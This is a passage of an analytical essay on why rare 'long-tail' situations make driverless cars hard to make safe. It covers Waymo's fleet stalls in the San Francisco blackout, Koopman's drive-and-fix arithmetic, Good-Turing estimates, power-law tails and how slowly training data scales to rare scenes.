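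Combining two channels also requires a rule for disagreements. If the car reacts whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses only what both miss, but it reacts to the false alarms of both. If each channel independently raises a false alarm in 1 percent of encounters, together they raise one in about 2 percent. If the car instead waits for both to agree, false alarms become rare but the miss rate roughly doubles. The gain from a second sensor therefore depends partly on how much unnecessary braking developers will accept, and Uber was willing to delay braking by one second to suppress false alarms.

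Keeping the channels separate also has disadvantages. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used separately developed software on the A320, A330 and A340, while Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it believed separation would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that catches errors in the requirements. Designers of driverless cars face a similar choice. A network that combines camera, lidar and radar data early can detect an object from faint traces in each, but all three sensors then depend on one network and one set of training data. A design can include both a combined network and a separate check, and the check is most useful when its developers share as little as possible with the main system.

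### One cause across a fleet

Different cars can also fail in the same way. Human drivers vary in their habits, but driverless cars from one company run much the same software and rely on the same support staff. If one of them can't handle a situation, any other that encounters it is likely to fail too.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights, and affected many Waymo cars at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes first ask a person in remote assistance to check that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so perception mostly worked. The problem came from so many cars sending requests at about the same time.

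According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars operated for some hours without notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo recovered the rest manually. The total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other reasons, so it overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals.

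The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Firefighters on their way to the electrical substation where the outage began had to move a Waymo car to let other units through. Another Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Seven of the reports were of Waymo cars blocking public transit vehicles. The city warns that its records are incomplete, because staff were busy with the emergency, and that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the outage.

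The confirmation request was a reasonable safeguard for one car at one broken signal. Waymo says it introduced the procedure out of caution early in its deployment, and that it had worked in smaller outages. It failed in the large outage because every car depended on the same pool of people.

Average demand is a poor guide to peak demand, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of 829 cars needs help during 1 percent of all minutes. If their needs are independent, about eight cars need help at once, and more than 20 almost never do. If a single cause instead affects every car during the same 1 percent of minutes, the average is still about eight, but all 829 cars need help at once. The bottom row of the earlier table shows the same effect for repeated looks.

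According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as a separate case.

To address the shared cause, Waymo added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces how many requests they send. Common software helps here because one update can correct the whole fleet, which isn't possible with a city's human drivers.

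But the second change applies only to power cuts. In November 2026 a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams. Waymo again paused its service in the city, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

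## How many rare situations add up to a large risk

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo made changes to handle power cuts, but these did not keep its cars from getting stuck in later floods. The company can fix the flooding problem too, but it will then have to deal with the next one. How much safer these fixes make the cars depends on how many kinds of problem there are and how often each arises.

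### Koopman's two cars

In his 2018 slides, Koopman imagined two cars that each meet an unsafe "surprise", a situation the developers did not build the car to handle, once every million miles. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once every 100 million miles, while the other faces 100,000 kinds, each arising once every 100 billion miles. The two cars therefore start with identical safety records.

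The developers then drive each car for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they meet. The car with 100 kinds meets each one about ten times, so with luck the developers fix them all. The car with 100,000 kinds meets only about 1 percent of them, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The team whose car has 100,000 kinds of problem fixes about 995 of them, compared with 100 for the other team, but each fix removes only a hundred-thousandth of the original total. The number of problems fixed is therefore a poor measure of progress.

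### The remaining-rate formula

Suppose kind *i* arises at random, at an average rate of *r*ᵢ per mile. The chance that it does not arise at all in *T* miles is exp(−*r*ᵢ*T*), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. If it has not arisen, nobody has fixed it, and it still contributes *r*ᵢ to the rate of surprises. If it has arisen, the engineers have fixed it and it contributes nothing. Adding up all the kinds gives the expected remaining rate:

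*R*(*T*) = Σ *r*ᵢ × exp(−*r*ᵢ*T*)

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived the same formula for software faults. They assumed that the rates stay constant, that engineers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that fixing one fault does not affect the others.

For Koopman's cars after a billion miles, the formula gives:

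- 100 kinds: 100 × 10⁻⁸ × exp(−10) = 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one surprise every 22 billion miles
- 100,000 kinds: 100,000 × 10⁻¹¹ × exp(−0.01) = 9.9 × 10⁻⁷, or one every 1.01 million miles

The 22 billion is an average over possible outcomes. In about 99.5 percent of cases the 100-kind car has no unfixed kinds left, and in the rest it usually has one.

The car that faces 100,000 kinds of rare situation does eventually improve, but it needs 230 billion miles to cut the risk from them tenfold, compared with 230 million for the car that faces 100 kinds. US drivers together cover 230 billion miles in about 25 days, but no test fleet comes close to that.

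The formula also shows that, at each stage, the kinds that contribute most are those that arise about once every *T* miles. Engineers have probably already fixed much more common kinds, and much rarer kinds seldom arise. The most any one kind can contribute is 1/(*eT*), so *N* faults leave a total rate of at most *N*/(*eT*), whatever their individual rates, as Bishop and Bloomfield showed.

After a billion miles, this bound guarantees the 100-kind car an average of at least 27 million miles between surprises. It guarantees the 100,000-kind car only 27,000 miles, which is worse than the car's starting point and so gives the developers no new information. The bound is useful only if they have some idea of how many kinds there are. Bishop and Bloomfield also noted that in the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and correction leave the failure rate unchanged.

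### Tails that follow a power law

In reality, some kinds of surprise would be rarer than others. A common model ranks the kinds by frequency and makes the rate of the *i*-th kind proportional to *i*^(−*b*), with *b* above 1 so that the rates add up to a finite total. A smaller *b* gives a heavier tail, which means that the rarer kinds make up more of that total. The tenth most common kind arises a hundredth as often as the most common one when *b* is 2, and about an eighteenth as often when *b* is 1.25.

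After *T* miles, the engineers have fixed most of the kinds that arise more than once every *T* miles. Those are the kinds up to a rank proportional to *T*^(1/*b*). Adding up the rates of the kinds beyond that rank gives a remaining rate that falls roughly as *T*^(−(*b* − 1)/*b*). A tenfold reduction then takes 10^(*b*/(*b* − 1)) times the miles:

| *b* | Miles needed for a tenfold reduction | Kinds to fix |
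|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times as many | 3 times as many |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

To cut its rate of surprises by another factor of ten, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles would have to reach a trillion miles if *b* = 1.25, but only 320 million if *b* = 3. How much Koopman's argument matters in practice therefore depends heavily on the shape of the real tail.

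### Estimating the share nobody has seen

Developers can't count the kinds of rare situation they haven't seen, but they can estimate how often those kinds will occur. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The method, called the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

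Suppose a fleet logs 20 surprises. Seven involve debris, five involve flooded lanes, and four involve police officers directing traffic. The other four are a loose horse, a fallen power line, a parade float and a sinkhole. Four kinds have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 4/20, or 20 percent.

This works because the next record should resemble the earlier ones. Each record in the log can be compared with the other 19 to see whether it is the only one of its kind. The horse is, but a flooded lane is not, because the log has four others. Four of the 20 records are the only ones of their kind, so the chance that the next record will be of a new kind should be about one in five.

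The chance that kind *i* arises exactly once in *T* miles is *r*ᵢ*T* × exp(−*r*ᵢ*T*), so the expected number of kinds seen once is *T* times the remaining rate, *R*(*T*). Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the miles driven therefore estimates the remaining rate, even if nobody knows how many kinds there are or what shape the tail has. For this to work, engineers have to keep counting each kind after they have fixed it.

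This would let a developer tell Koopman's two cars apart well before a billion miles. After 100 million miles, each car has encountered about 100 surprises. For the car with 100 possible kinds of surprise, about 37 of those surprises are the only ones of their kind so far, so the estimated unseen share is 37 percent. For the car with 100,000 possible kinds, nearly every surprise is the only one of its kind, and the estimate is above 99 percent.

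The estimate depends on how finely people divide events into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied the approach to machine learning, using movement data from wearable sensors. Sorting the data by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. Each refinement raised the share of data in states with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples.

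Pal and colleagues found almost the same figure in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take the match as a sign that the problem is general. The match may have more to do with how the events were classified, because if the categories are fine enough, almost any dataset will seem to be missing most of what could happen. For a driverless car, a sensible rule is to treat two events as the same kind if one fix handles both.

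Good-Turing also assumes that observations are independent, but surprises often come in bursts. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, an excerpt from the 2019 paper by Kane, Black and Koopman, cites extreme weather and unusual-looking pedestrians at Halloween as examples. Forty flooded lanes in one storm add 40 records to the log, but developers learn much less from them than from 40 separate events.

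### How severity changes the ranking

Koopman's example treats all surprises as equally harmful. In his 2026 essay, he compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A researcher who records the results of a million Powerball tickets will probably see no prize of $1 million or more, although those prizes are the main reason people play. Koopman calculates that the odds of dying in a car crash in one mile of driving are about the same as those of winning the jackpot with three tickets.

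Ranking surprises by risk, meaning probability times severity, can give a different order from ranking them by frequency. This invented example has three kinds of surprise, and the last column applies the remaining-rate formula after 100 million miles of driving and fixing:

| Surprise | Arises once every | Harm each time | Harm per billion miles at the start | Harm per billion miles afterwards |
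|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car scrapes debris | 1 million miles | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Car enters a flooded road | 100 million miles | 50 | 500 | 184 |
| Car hits a fallen motorcyclist | 1 billion miles | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,810 |

Debris is by far the most frequent surprise, but the fallen motorcyclist accounts for twice as much total harm. Driving and fixing cuts surprises per billion miles by more than 99 percent, from 1,011 to about five, but it cuts harm by only 43 percent. A company that reported only the number of incidents would greatly overstate how much safer its cars had become.

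Rarity alone doesn't make a situation dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues point out that some rare cases are easy even if they never came up during development. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026) therefore measures rarity and difficulty separately, and notes that a rare pattern can have a high error rate yet add little to the average risk.

The cases a model predicts worst are also not always the most dangerous. *SAIL* (2026), a study of software that predicts the paths of road users, separately ranked cases by prediction error, collision risk and complexity. The top cases in the three rankings overlapped less and less as the selection narrowed from the top 20 percent to the top 5 percent. Engineers who collect only the cases their model gets most wrong will therefore miss many of those most likely to end in a collision.

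### Larger fleets meet rare events more often

A larger fleet meets each rare event more often, even if the rate per mile stays the same. Suppose each car drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 1,000 cars meets a once-in-a-billion-miles situation about every 20 years, while a fleet of 100,000 cars meets it about five times a year. Koopman attributes the growing concern about edge cases in 2026 to this kind of expansion. The number of incidents in the news can therefore rise while the rate per mile stays constant or even falls.

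The car that faces 100,000 kinds of rare situations needs 230 billion miles of driving to improve tenfold. The larger fleet would cover that distance in 46 years, compared with 4,600 years for the smaller fleet.

However, a larger fleet also exposes more cars while engineers work on a fix. If a fix takes a month, the fleet of 100,000 drives another 417 million miles, and a once-in-a-billion-miles situation has about a one-in-three chance of arising again. For the fleet of 1,000, the chance is about 0.4 percent. Bursts make this worse. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* compares them to a "zero day attack" in computer security, where attackers exploit a flaw before anyone can fix it.

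### Evidence on the shape of the tail

In 2018, Koopman was tentative about whether the distribution has a heavy tail. The slide after the two cars is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, which gives the abstract of his position paper from that year, states only that a heavy tail "could" keep a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from achieving acceptable safety. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much.

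Four years later, Liu and Feng (2022) wrote in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the "long-tail challenge" was often discussed but still had, to their knowledge, no definition or analysis of its properties.

Most of the newer datasets described as "long tail" measure how rare certain scenes are, rather than how many kinds of rare scene there are. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo researchers searched driving data automatically for difficult scenarios and found 6,888 miles of them, or 0.1 percent of the total. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 percent of these, leaving 0.03 percent of the total, but that percentage would be the same whether the scenes were of 50 kinds or 50,000.

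Some definitions of the long tail are also very broad. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset in which night driving counts as part of the long tail because 88 percent of the scenarios took place by day.

*SearchAD* (2026), a dataset by Embacher and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the shape of the long tail. It labels 90 rare classes of object and scene in 423,798 images, without selecting unusual scenes beforehand. Voxel51's *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from a company that sells tools for managing such data, reports counts ranging from about 125,000 traffic cones down to 32 firefighters, 14 donkeys and 6 medical personnel.

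If traffic cones are the most common of the 90 classes and medical personnel the rarest, a power law through those two points has a *b* of about 2.2. A tenfold reduction would then take about 67 times the miles. This figure is very rough, because two points aren't enough to show that the counts follow a power law, and the list of classes leaves out anything the researchers didn't think of. The classes are also kinds of object, most of which a car may handle well.

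*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a heavy-tailed curve to driving data from several regions, for both human and automated drivers. But the curve describes variation in how vehicles move, and extreme manoeuvres could be common even if there were few kinds of dangerous scene.

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses the same values for *b*, 2 and 1.25, and argues that heavy tails also slow down training. These values are assumptions in a mathematical model, not measurements of roads.

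Software faults have a longer record. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, examined data on IBM software in which the more frequent bugs followed a distribution equivalent to *b* = 2. The tail was lighter among rarer bugs, so a tenfold improvement took only about ten times as much testing. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite a later analysis in which a log-normal distribution fitted the IBM data better than a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the fault rates follow a bell curve, so few faults are extremely rare.

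Roads may differ from software because their variety comes from the outside world and not only from code. But the IBM data show that a tail can look like a power law over the measured range and become lighter beyond it. So the evidence supports the claim that roads produce many kinds of rare scenes, but it does not show whether the tail is so heavy that fixing problems gradually would not be enough. A developer's log of how often each kind of surprise occurred would be much better evidence than any of these datasets.

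### How much one fix covers

Koopman's 100,000-kind car improves so little partly because each fix covers only one kind. If fixes generalise, the result changes completely. This table applies the remaining-rate formula to the same car after the same billion miles:

| Kinds covered by one fix | Separate fixes needed | Miles between surprises afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.01 million |
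| 10 | 10,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 22 billion |

If each fix covers 1,000 kinds of rare situation, a car that faces 100,000 kinds becomes mathematically identical to one that faces 100. Most disagreement about the heavy tail is about which row of this table describes a real system.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, agree that rare scenarios together dominate the safety risk, but argue that the tail is "enumerable" with the right tools. Mobileye's tool Meteor uses a model that interprets images and text to look for a pattern behind a failure. In one example, the suggested pattern is that a detector misses people unless their head, torso and legs are visible. Meteor then searches the company's recordings for related cases, such as feet hidden by a car's hood or a person in draped clothing. If the detector does worse than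 average on these too, Meteor adds them to the training data. When there are too few recordings, it generates realistic video.

This is a plausible way to make one fix cover many situations. In a simpler example, Uber changed its software after the Tempe crash to keep an object's history when its class changes. This helps with any object the software keeps reclassifying, not just a woman with a bicycle. But the Mobileye post gives no failure rates from before and after, and Mobileye benefits if people believe rare situations are manageable.

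Koopman doubts that such methods will be enough, because many edge cases are combinations of ordinary things whose meaning depends on local knowledge, such as chairs that residents use to reserve parking spaces, or students who run across a busy road because a class is about to start. He expects generated training data to help with some combinations, but considers the number of edge cases effectively infinite. This claim is hard to test, because a list of odd situations doesn't show how many of them need separate fixes.

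### Faulty fixes and new kinds

The remaining-rate formula assumes that every fix works the first time, but occasional failures make little difference. If each attempt succeeds 85 percent of the time, the 100-kind car still meets only one surprise every 4.9 billion miles. But if engineers need to see each kind ten times before they can fix it, 46 percent of the kinds remain unfixed after a billion miles, and the car goes only 2.2 million miles between surprises.

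A fix can also create a new fault. In one experiment that Bishop and Bloomfield analysed, a faulty correction caused an unusually early failure but had little effect on later progress. The danger is greater with a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour on scenes unrelated to the fix. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) examines one form of this, forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when developers train it further for driving. If every fix created one new fault as frequent as the old one, the rate of surprises would never fall. Engineers can reduce this risk by rerunning earlier tests after every change, although those tests cover only known situations.

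Some fixes don't work. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report on a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning, which trains one system to go from sensor data to driving decisions, makes unwanted behavior harder to remove.

New kinds of surprise also keep appearing. Suppose one new kind appears each week, the fleet eventually meets all of them, and each fix removes one kind. In the long run, the fleet will then meet about one surprise a week, however good the engineers are. That is one every 96 million miles for the fleet of 100,000 cars and one every million miles for the fleet of 1,000. New kinds of surprise therefore set a minimum rate per mile, but that rate may be very low for a large fleet.

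Moving a self-driving car to a new city can cause a more sudden setback. Bishop and Bloomfield describe a telephone exchange system whose reliability fell after long use, apparently because new installations used it in ways that activated dormant faults. Brady and colleagues explain that testing removes the bugs it triggers and leaves the rest until somebody uses the program differently. Similarly, driving in Phoenix does little to expose problems that arise only in snow.

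### The objection that real tails are bounded

A single car crash can kill only so many people, and an insurer can't lose more than the total value of its policies. Some illustrations of heavy tails, however, depend on unlimited losses. For example, if an insurer's claims follow a sufficiently heavy power law, the average claim is infinite, and preventing all the smaller fires doesn't save the company.

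That objection doesn't affect Koopman's example, which needs many kinds of surprise but already assumes a finite number, and doesn't need any of them to cause extreme harm. Because the number is finite, fixing surprises is guaranteed to work eventually, but the benefit comes only when the fleet has driven about as far as the typical distance between two surprises of the same kind. For the car that faces 100,000 kinds of surprise, that distance is 100 billion miles.

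A stronger form of the objection is that a heavy tail limits how quickly a car improves but doesn't determine how dangerous it is to begin with. Even if fixes never improved the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, it would still meet only one surprise every million miles. If fewer than about one in five of those surprises led to a serious-injury crash, the car could match the human benchmark of 0.21 such crashes per million miles, provided that it had few crashes from other causes.

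Koopman writes in his 2026 essay that safety never required catching every edge case, only enough that people will accept the risk from the rest. Judging by news reports about driverless taxis, he thinks the industry is at least a decade from that point, if it can get there at all. He gives no calculation for this estimate, and news reports are weak evidence for it, because the number of incidents rises with fleet size even when the rate per mile does not.

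## Why more training data reaches rare cases slowly

In the drive-and-fix arithmetic, a kind of surprise counts as solved once the fleet has encountered it and engineers have responded. If they respond by adding recordings to the training data, one example is rarely enough, and a network may need more examples for rarer scenes.

### Learning by small corrections

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs a small batch of examples through the network, compares the output with the labels, and calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the error. These rates of change make up the gradient. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then takes the next batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, where "stochastic" means that each batch is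 a random sample of the data.

Training steps have to be small because the network uses the same weights for every scene. A correction large enough to teach it about a fallen motorcyclist from one recording would probably damage its handling of parked cars. The network therefore needs many small corrections in the same direction to learn a scene, and a rare scene that makes up one in a million examples supplies only one correction in every million.

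Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue in their May 2026 analysis of learning in the tail that a scene ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. It would need only ten times as much if those other corrections had no effect on the rare scene.

### Noise from ordinary scenes

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua set up a simplified world in which one common type of scene makes up 90 percent of the examples, and a great many rare scenes share the other 10 percent. The common scene has two correct answers, each appearing half the time. On a real road, these might be passing a double-parked van and waiting behind it. Each rare scene has only one correct answer.

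A recording shows what one driver did. Even if the network has already learned that passing and waiting are equally good, one recording pulls it toward passing and another toward waiting. These pulls cancel on average but not exactly, just as a thousand coin tosses seldom give exactly 500 heads. After *T* examples, the leftover pull is roughly proportional to √*T*. Only about 1/√*d* of it lies in the direction that matters for a particular rare scene, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the network's input, so the leftover pull in that direction is about √(*T*/*d*).

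The rare scene's own corrections all point the same way. If the scene has probability *p*, it appears about *pT* times, so its signal grows as *pT*. Dividing the signal by the noise gives *p*√(*Td*). This ratio has to reach about 1 before the network can learn the scene reliably, which requires

*T* ≥ 1/(*d* × *p*²), approximately.

With an invented *d* of 1,000, the formula gives:

| Share of examples | Examples needed | Times the scene has appeared by then |
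|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 billion | 10,000 |

A scene that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many appearances before the network learns it, because more noise builds up between appearances. Each appearance also takes ten times as long to arrive, so the total training needed rises a hundredfold.

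After *T* examples, the network has learned the scenes with *p* above about 1/√(*dT*) and still fails on the rarer ones. If the frequencies follow the power law described earlier, with exponent *b*, the combined share of the unlearned scenes falls as *T*^(−(*b* − 1)/(2*b*)). For *b* = 2, the share falls as *T*^(−1/4), so a tenfold reduction in error takes 10,000 times as much data. For *b* = 1.25, it falls as *T*^(−0.1), and the same reduction takes 10 billion times as much. Noise makes both figures the square of those in the drive-and-fix arithmetic, where one encounter is enough and the same reductions took 100 and 100,000 times the miles.

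### Limits of the analysis

In the derivation, the network updates after every example, whereas real training uses batches, but this makes little difference. A batch of 100 averages out some of the noise but uses 100 examples, so the total number of examples needed stays about the same.

A more serious limit of the theoretical model is that its rare scenes have nothing useful in common. Their correct answers can be set at random, so learning one doesn't help with the next. Koopman's car is similar, in that each fix covers only one kind of surprise. On a real road, however, a fallen motorcyclist resembles a fallen cyclist, and a network that learns one may do better on the other.

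The construction also has just one hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would scale even worse, because the noise compounds from layer to layer. But depth also helps a network reuse features across scenes, so deeper networks could instead scale better.

Their employer, Mobileye, has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells a system that uses end-to-end models as components, in competition with purely end-to-end learning, and the post ends with a link to the company's own data-mining tool.

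### An exponent from the wrong paper

The post cites "the Chinchilla law" for language models as real-world support. Under this law, error supposedly falls as *T*^(−α) with α below 0.1. At α = 0.1, reducing error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

The Chinchilla paper gives a different number. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, as

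*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text. The exponent for data is 0.28. A refit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) raised it to about 0.35. The figure in the post matches an older study by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which put the data exponent at 0.095.

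With an exponent of 0.28, a hundredfold reduction takes about 14 million times as much data instead of 10²⁰ times. The two exponents don't measure quite the same thing, because the Chinchilla exponent applies only to the loss above a floor of 1.69, while Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss without a floor. Fitting a curve that flattens toward a floor with a formula that has no floor gives a smaller exponent, which may account for part of the difference.

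The correction does not affect the derivation, and collecting 14 million times as much driving data is still infeasible. But the theory's *T*^(−0.1) no longer appears to match real models. Slow scaling may also have causes other than heavy tails. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted the data exponents of small language models from two other properties of text: how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much a longer context helps in guessing the next word. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also questions the popular idea that these curves come from power laws already in the data. A slow learning curve is therefore weak evidence that rare scenes are the cause.

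### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng reach a similar conclusion without assuming a heavy tail. In the 2024 version of their paper, they argue that the problem arises whenever safety-critical events are rare, whatever the shape of the distribution. They call this the "curse of rarity".

One analysis divides the training data into normal events, whose corrections average out to zero, and critical events, which make up a share ρ of the data and supply all the useful information. A training program can estimate the gradient from all the events or set the normal events' contributions to zero. Both estimates are right on average. But if the corrections from normal and critical events are about equally large, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of the second. If one example in a million is critical, the program would need at least a million times as many examples per step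 to make the first estimate as precise as the second. Both estimates use the same number of critical events, so the extra variance comes entirely from the normal ones.

The theorem's two assumptions fit different stages of training. Liu and Feng note that the corrections are most nearly equal in size at the start, when the weights are random. But a perception network is still learning a great deal from ordinary scenes at that point, including what people and cars look like, so their corrections don't average out to zero. Later they do average out, but they are also small because the network already handles most ordinary scenes well. The factor of a million is therefore probably too high for perception. The ambiguous scenes in Mobileye's analysis are the exception, since they keep producing large corrections that cancel.

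Driving scenes are also high-dimensional. They depend on the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby, so critical events are scattered over a huge number of combinations, and two of them may have little in common. Approximating a function of ten variables on a grid to within an error of 0.1 can take about 10¹⁰ points. Deep learning handles many variables well when it has plenty of data, but data on rare events is scarce. The shortage gets worse as cars get safer, because safer cars produce fewer critical events to learn from.

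Liu and Feng point out that a network needs examples of near misses, in which the car avoided a collision, as well as crashes. Training on crashes alone would give it the penalty for bad decisions without the reward for good ones.

### What more driving data has achieved

Driving companies have begun to publish their own learning curves. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple network from the chipmaker NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings. The network predicts the car's path from camera images, and its error is the distance between the car's predicted position after three seconds and its actual position with a human driving. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours cut the average error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or 2.6 percent. By extrapolation, reducing the error by a further 1 percent would take about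 4,000 more hours, 3 percent would take 29,000, and 5 percent would take 273,000.

Lane changes made up 3 percent of the data, and their error fell more slowly than the error for staying in lane over the full range of dataset sizes. But a larger network matched the smaller one's best overall result with 63 percent less data, and its best result on lane changes with 78 percent less. The smaller network's limited capacity therefore accounted for part of the apparent data shortage, and increasing capacity helped more with lane changes, the less common manoeuvre. Lane changes are far too common to be edge cases, though, so this result only hints at how rarer cases would behave.

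The network did much worse when it had to drive a simulated car. On two quiet highway routes, the distance between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of training data and stayed at around one kilometre. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors that take the car into situations human drivers rarely get into, such as drifting toward the edge of the road. The recordings contain few examples of how to recover. These situations are edge cases in the sense used here, and more recordings of competent driving add few of them.

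Waymo's results are more encouraging. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, about 55 times as much, and increased model size, data and computing power together. Failures in simulation fell as a power law of computing power. The test scenarios were selected to be varied and interesting, so the gain probably extends beyond routine driving. However, the study counts a scenario as failed if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. The total therefore mixes crashes with hesitation, and common situations with rare ones.

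These models also start from a list of objects that a perception system has already detected, so their improvement doesn't show whether more data would help a camera network detect a person in unfamiliar clothing. The training loss showed signs of flattening at the largest scales. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the limited dataset and information lost between perception and the model.

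### Giving rare scenes more weight

Under the signal-to-noise formula, developers could reduce the number of training examples required by showing the network a rare scene more often than it occurs in the data. Showing it *k* times as often changes *p* to *kp* and cuts the required number by a factor of *k*², so showing it 100 times as often would cut the number by a factor of 10,000.

In the formula, all examples of a rare scene are identical, so a repeated example is as good as a new one. In practice, a network trained on the same ten recordings a thousand times may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. Heavy weighting can also cause false alarms, because it trains the network as if fallen motorcyclists were far more common than they are. According to Liu and Feng, rebalancing methods usually cope with imbalances of less than 1,000 to 1, whereas safety-critical perception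 often involves more than 1,000,000 to 1.

New recordings of rare scenes are better than repeated ones, but someone has to find them. Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that the mix of data strongly affects how well scaling works. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises their result as showing that adding rare scenarios works better than adding random ones. In the 2024 study too, prediction error followed a power law, but performance in simulation did not.

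For example, to mine recordings for the *WOD-E2E* dataset, Waymo's engineers wrote rules for categories such as construction, debris and cyclists, including one for cyclists who lose control near the car. The rules run on labels that Waymo's existing software produces automatically. A Gemini model also searched the recordings for particular rare objects. After human review, the dataset contained 4,021 short clips, 2,037 of them for training.

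This kind of search can miss objects, because a rule about an object cannot fire if the existing software fails to detect it, and a search by name works only for things that somebody thought of. To address this, Tesla has proposed shadow mode, which compares what the software would have done with what the human driver did and flags the disagreements. It can catch a missed object without anyone naming it, but Liu and Feng found no published details of how well it works.

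### What the Waymo benchmark measures

*WOD-E2E* also tests models. For each scene, Waymo's raters scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. A model whose planned path stays close to a rated path earns that path's score. The score falls as the plan departs from the rated path, to a minimum of 4. All the test scenes come from the long tail, so any improvement in the score comes from rare scenes.

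Training on the rare clips raised the score of Waymo's simple baseline model from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and generating several plans per scene raised it to 7.39. The gain from the rare clips was no larger than the gain from the extra cameras.

The score is a loose measure of safety. At speeds above about 25 mph, a plan can be almost six feet to one side of the rated path after five seconds and still get full marks, although six feet can determine whether a car hits a cyclist. The benchmark is still more informative about rare scenes than the average distance errors used in many scaling studies. Across 19 entries, Waymo found only a mild correlation between average distance error and score.

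### Generated and simulated scenes

When a search finds too few examples, developers can make more. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a simulator called Genario, which takes a failure that the Meteor tool has found and recreates it in snow, glare or darkness, with obstacles of different shapes and sizes. This raises *p* in the formula without any more driving. *SimScale* (2025) uses large-scale simulation of camera images for the same purpose, arguing that gains from real recordings diminish and collecting them is expensive.

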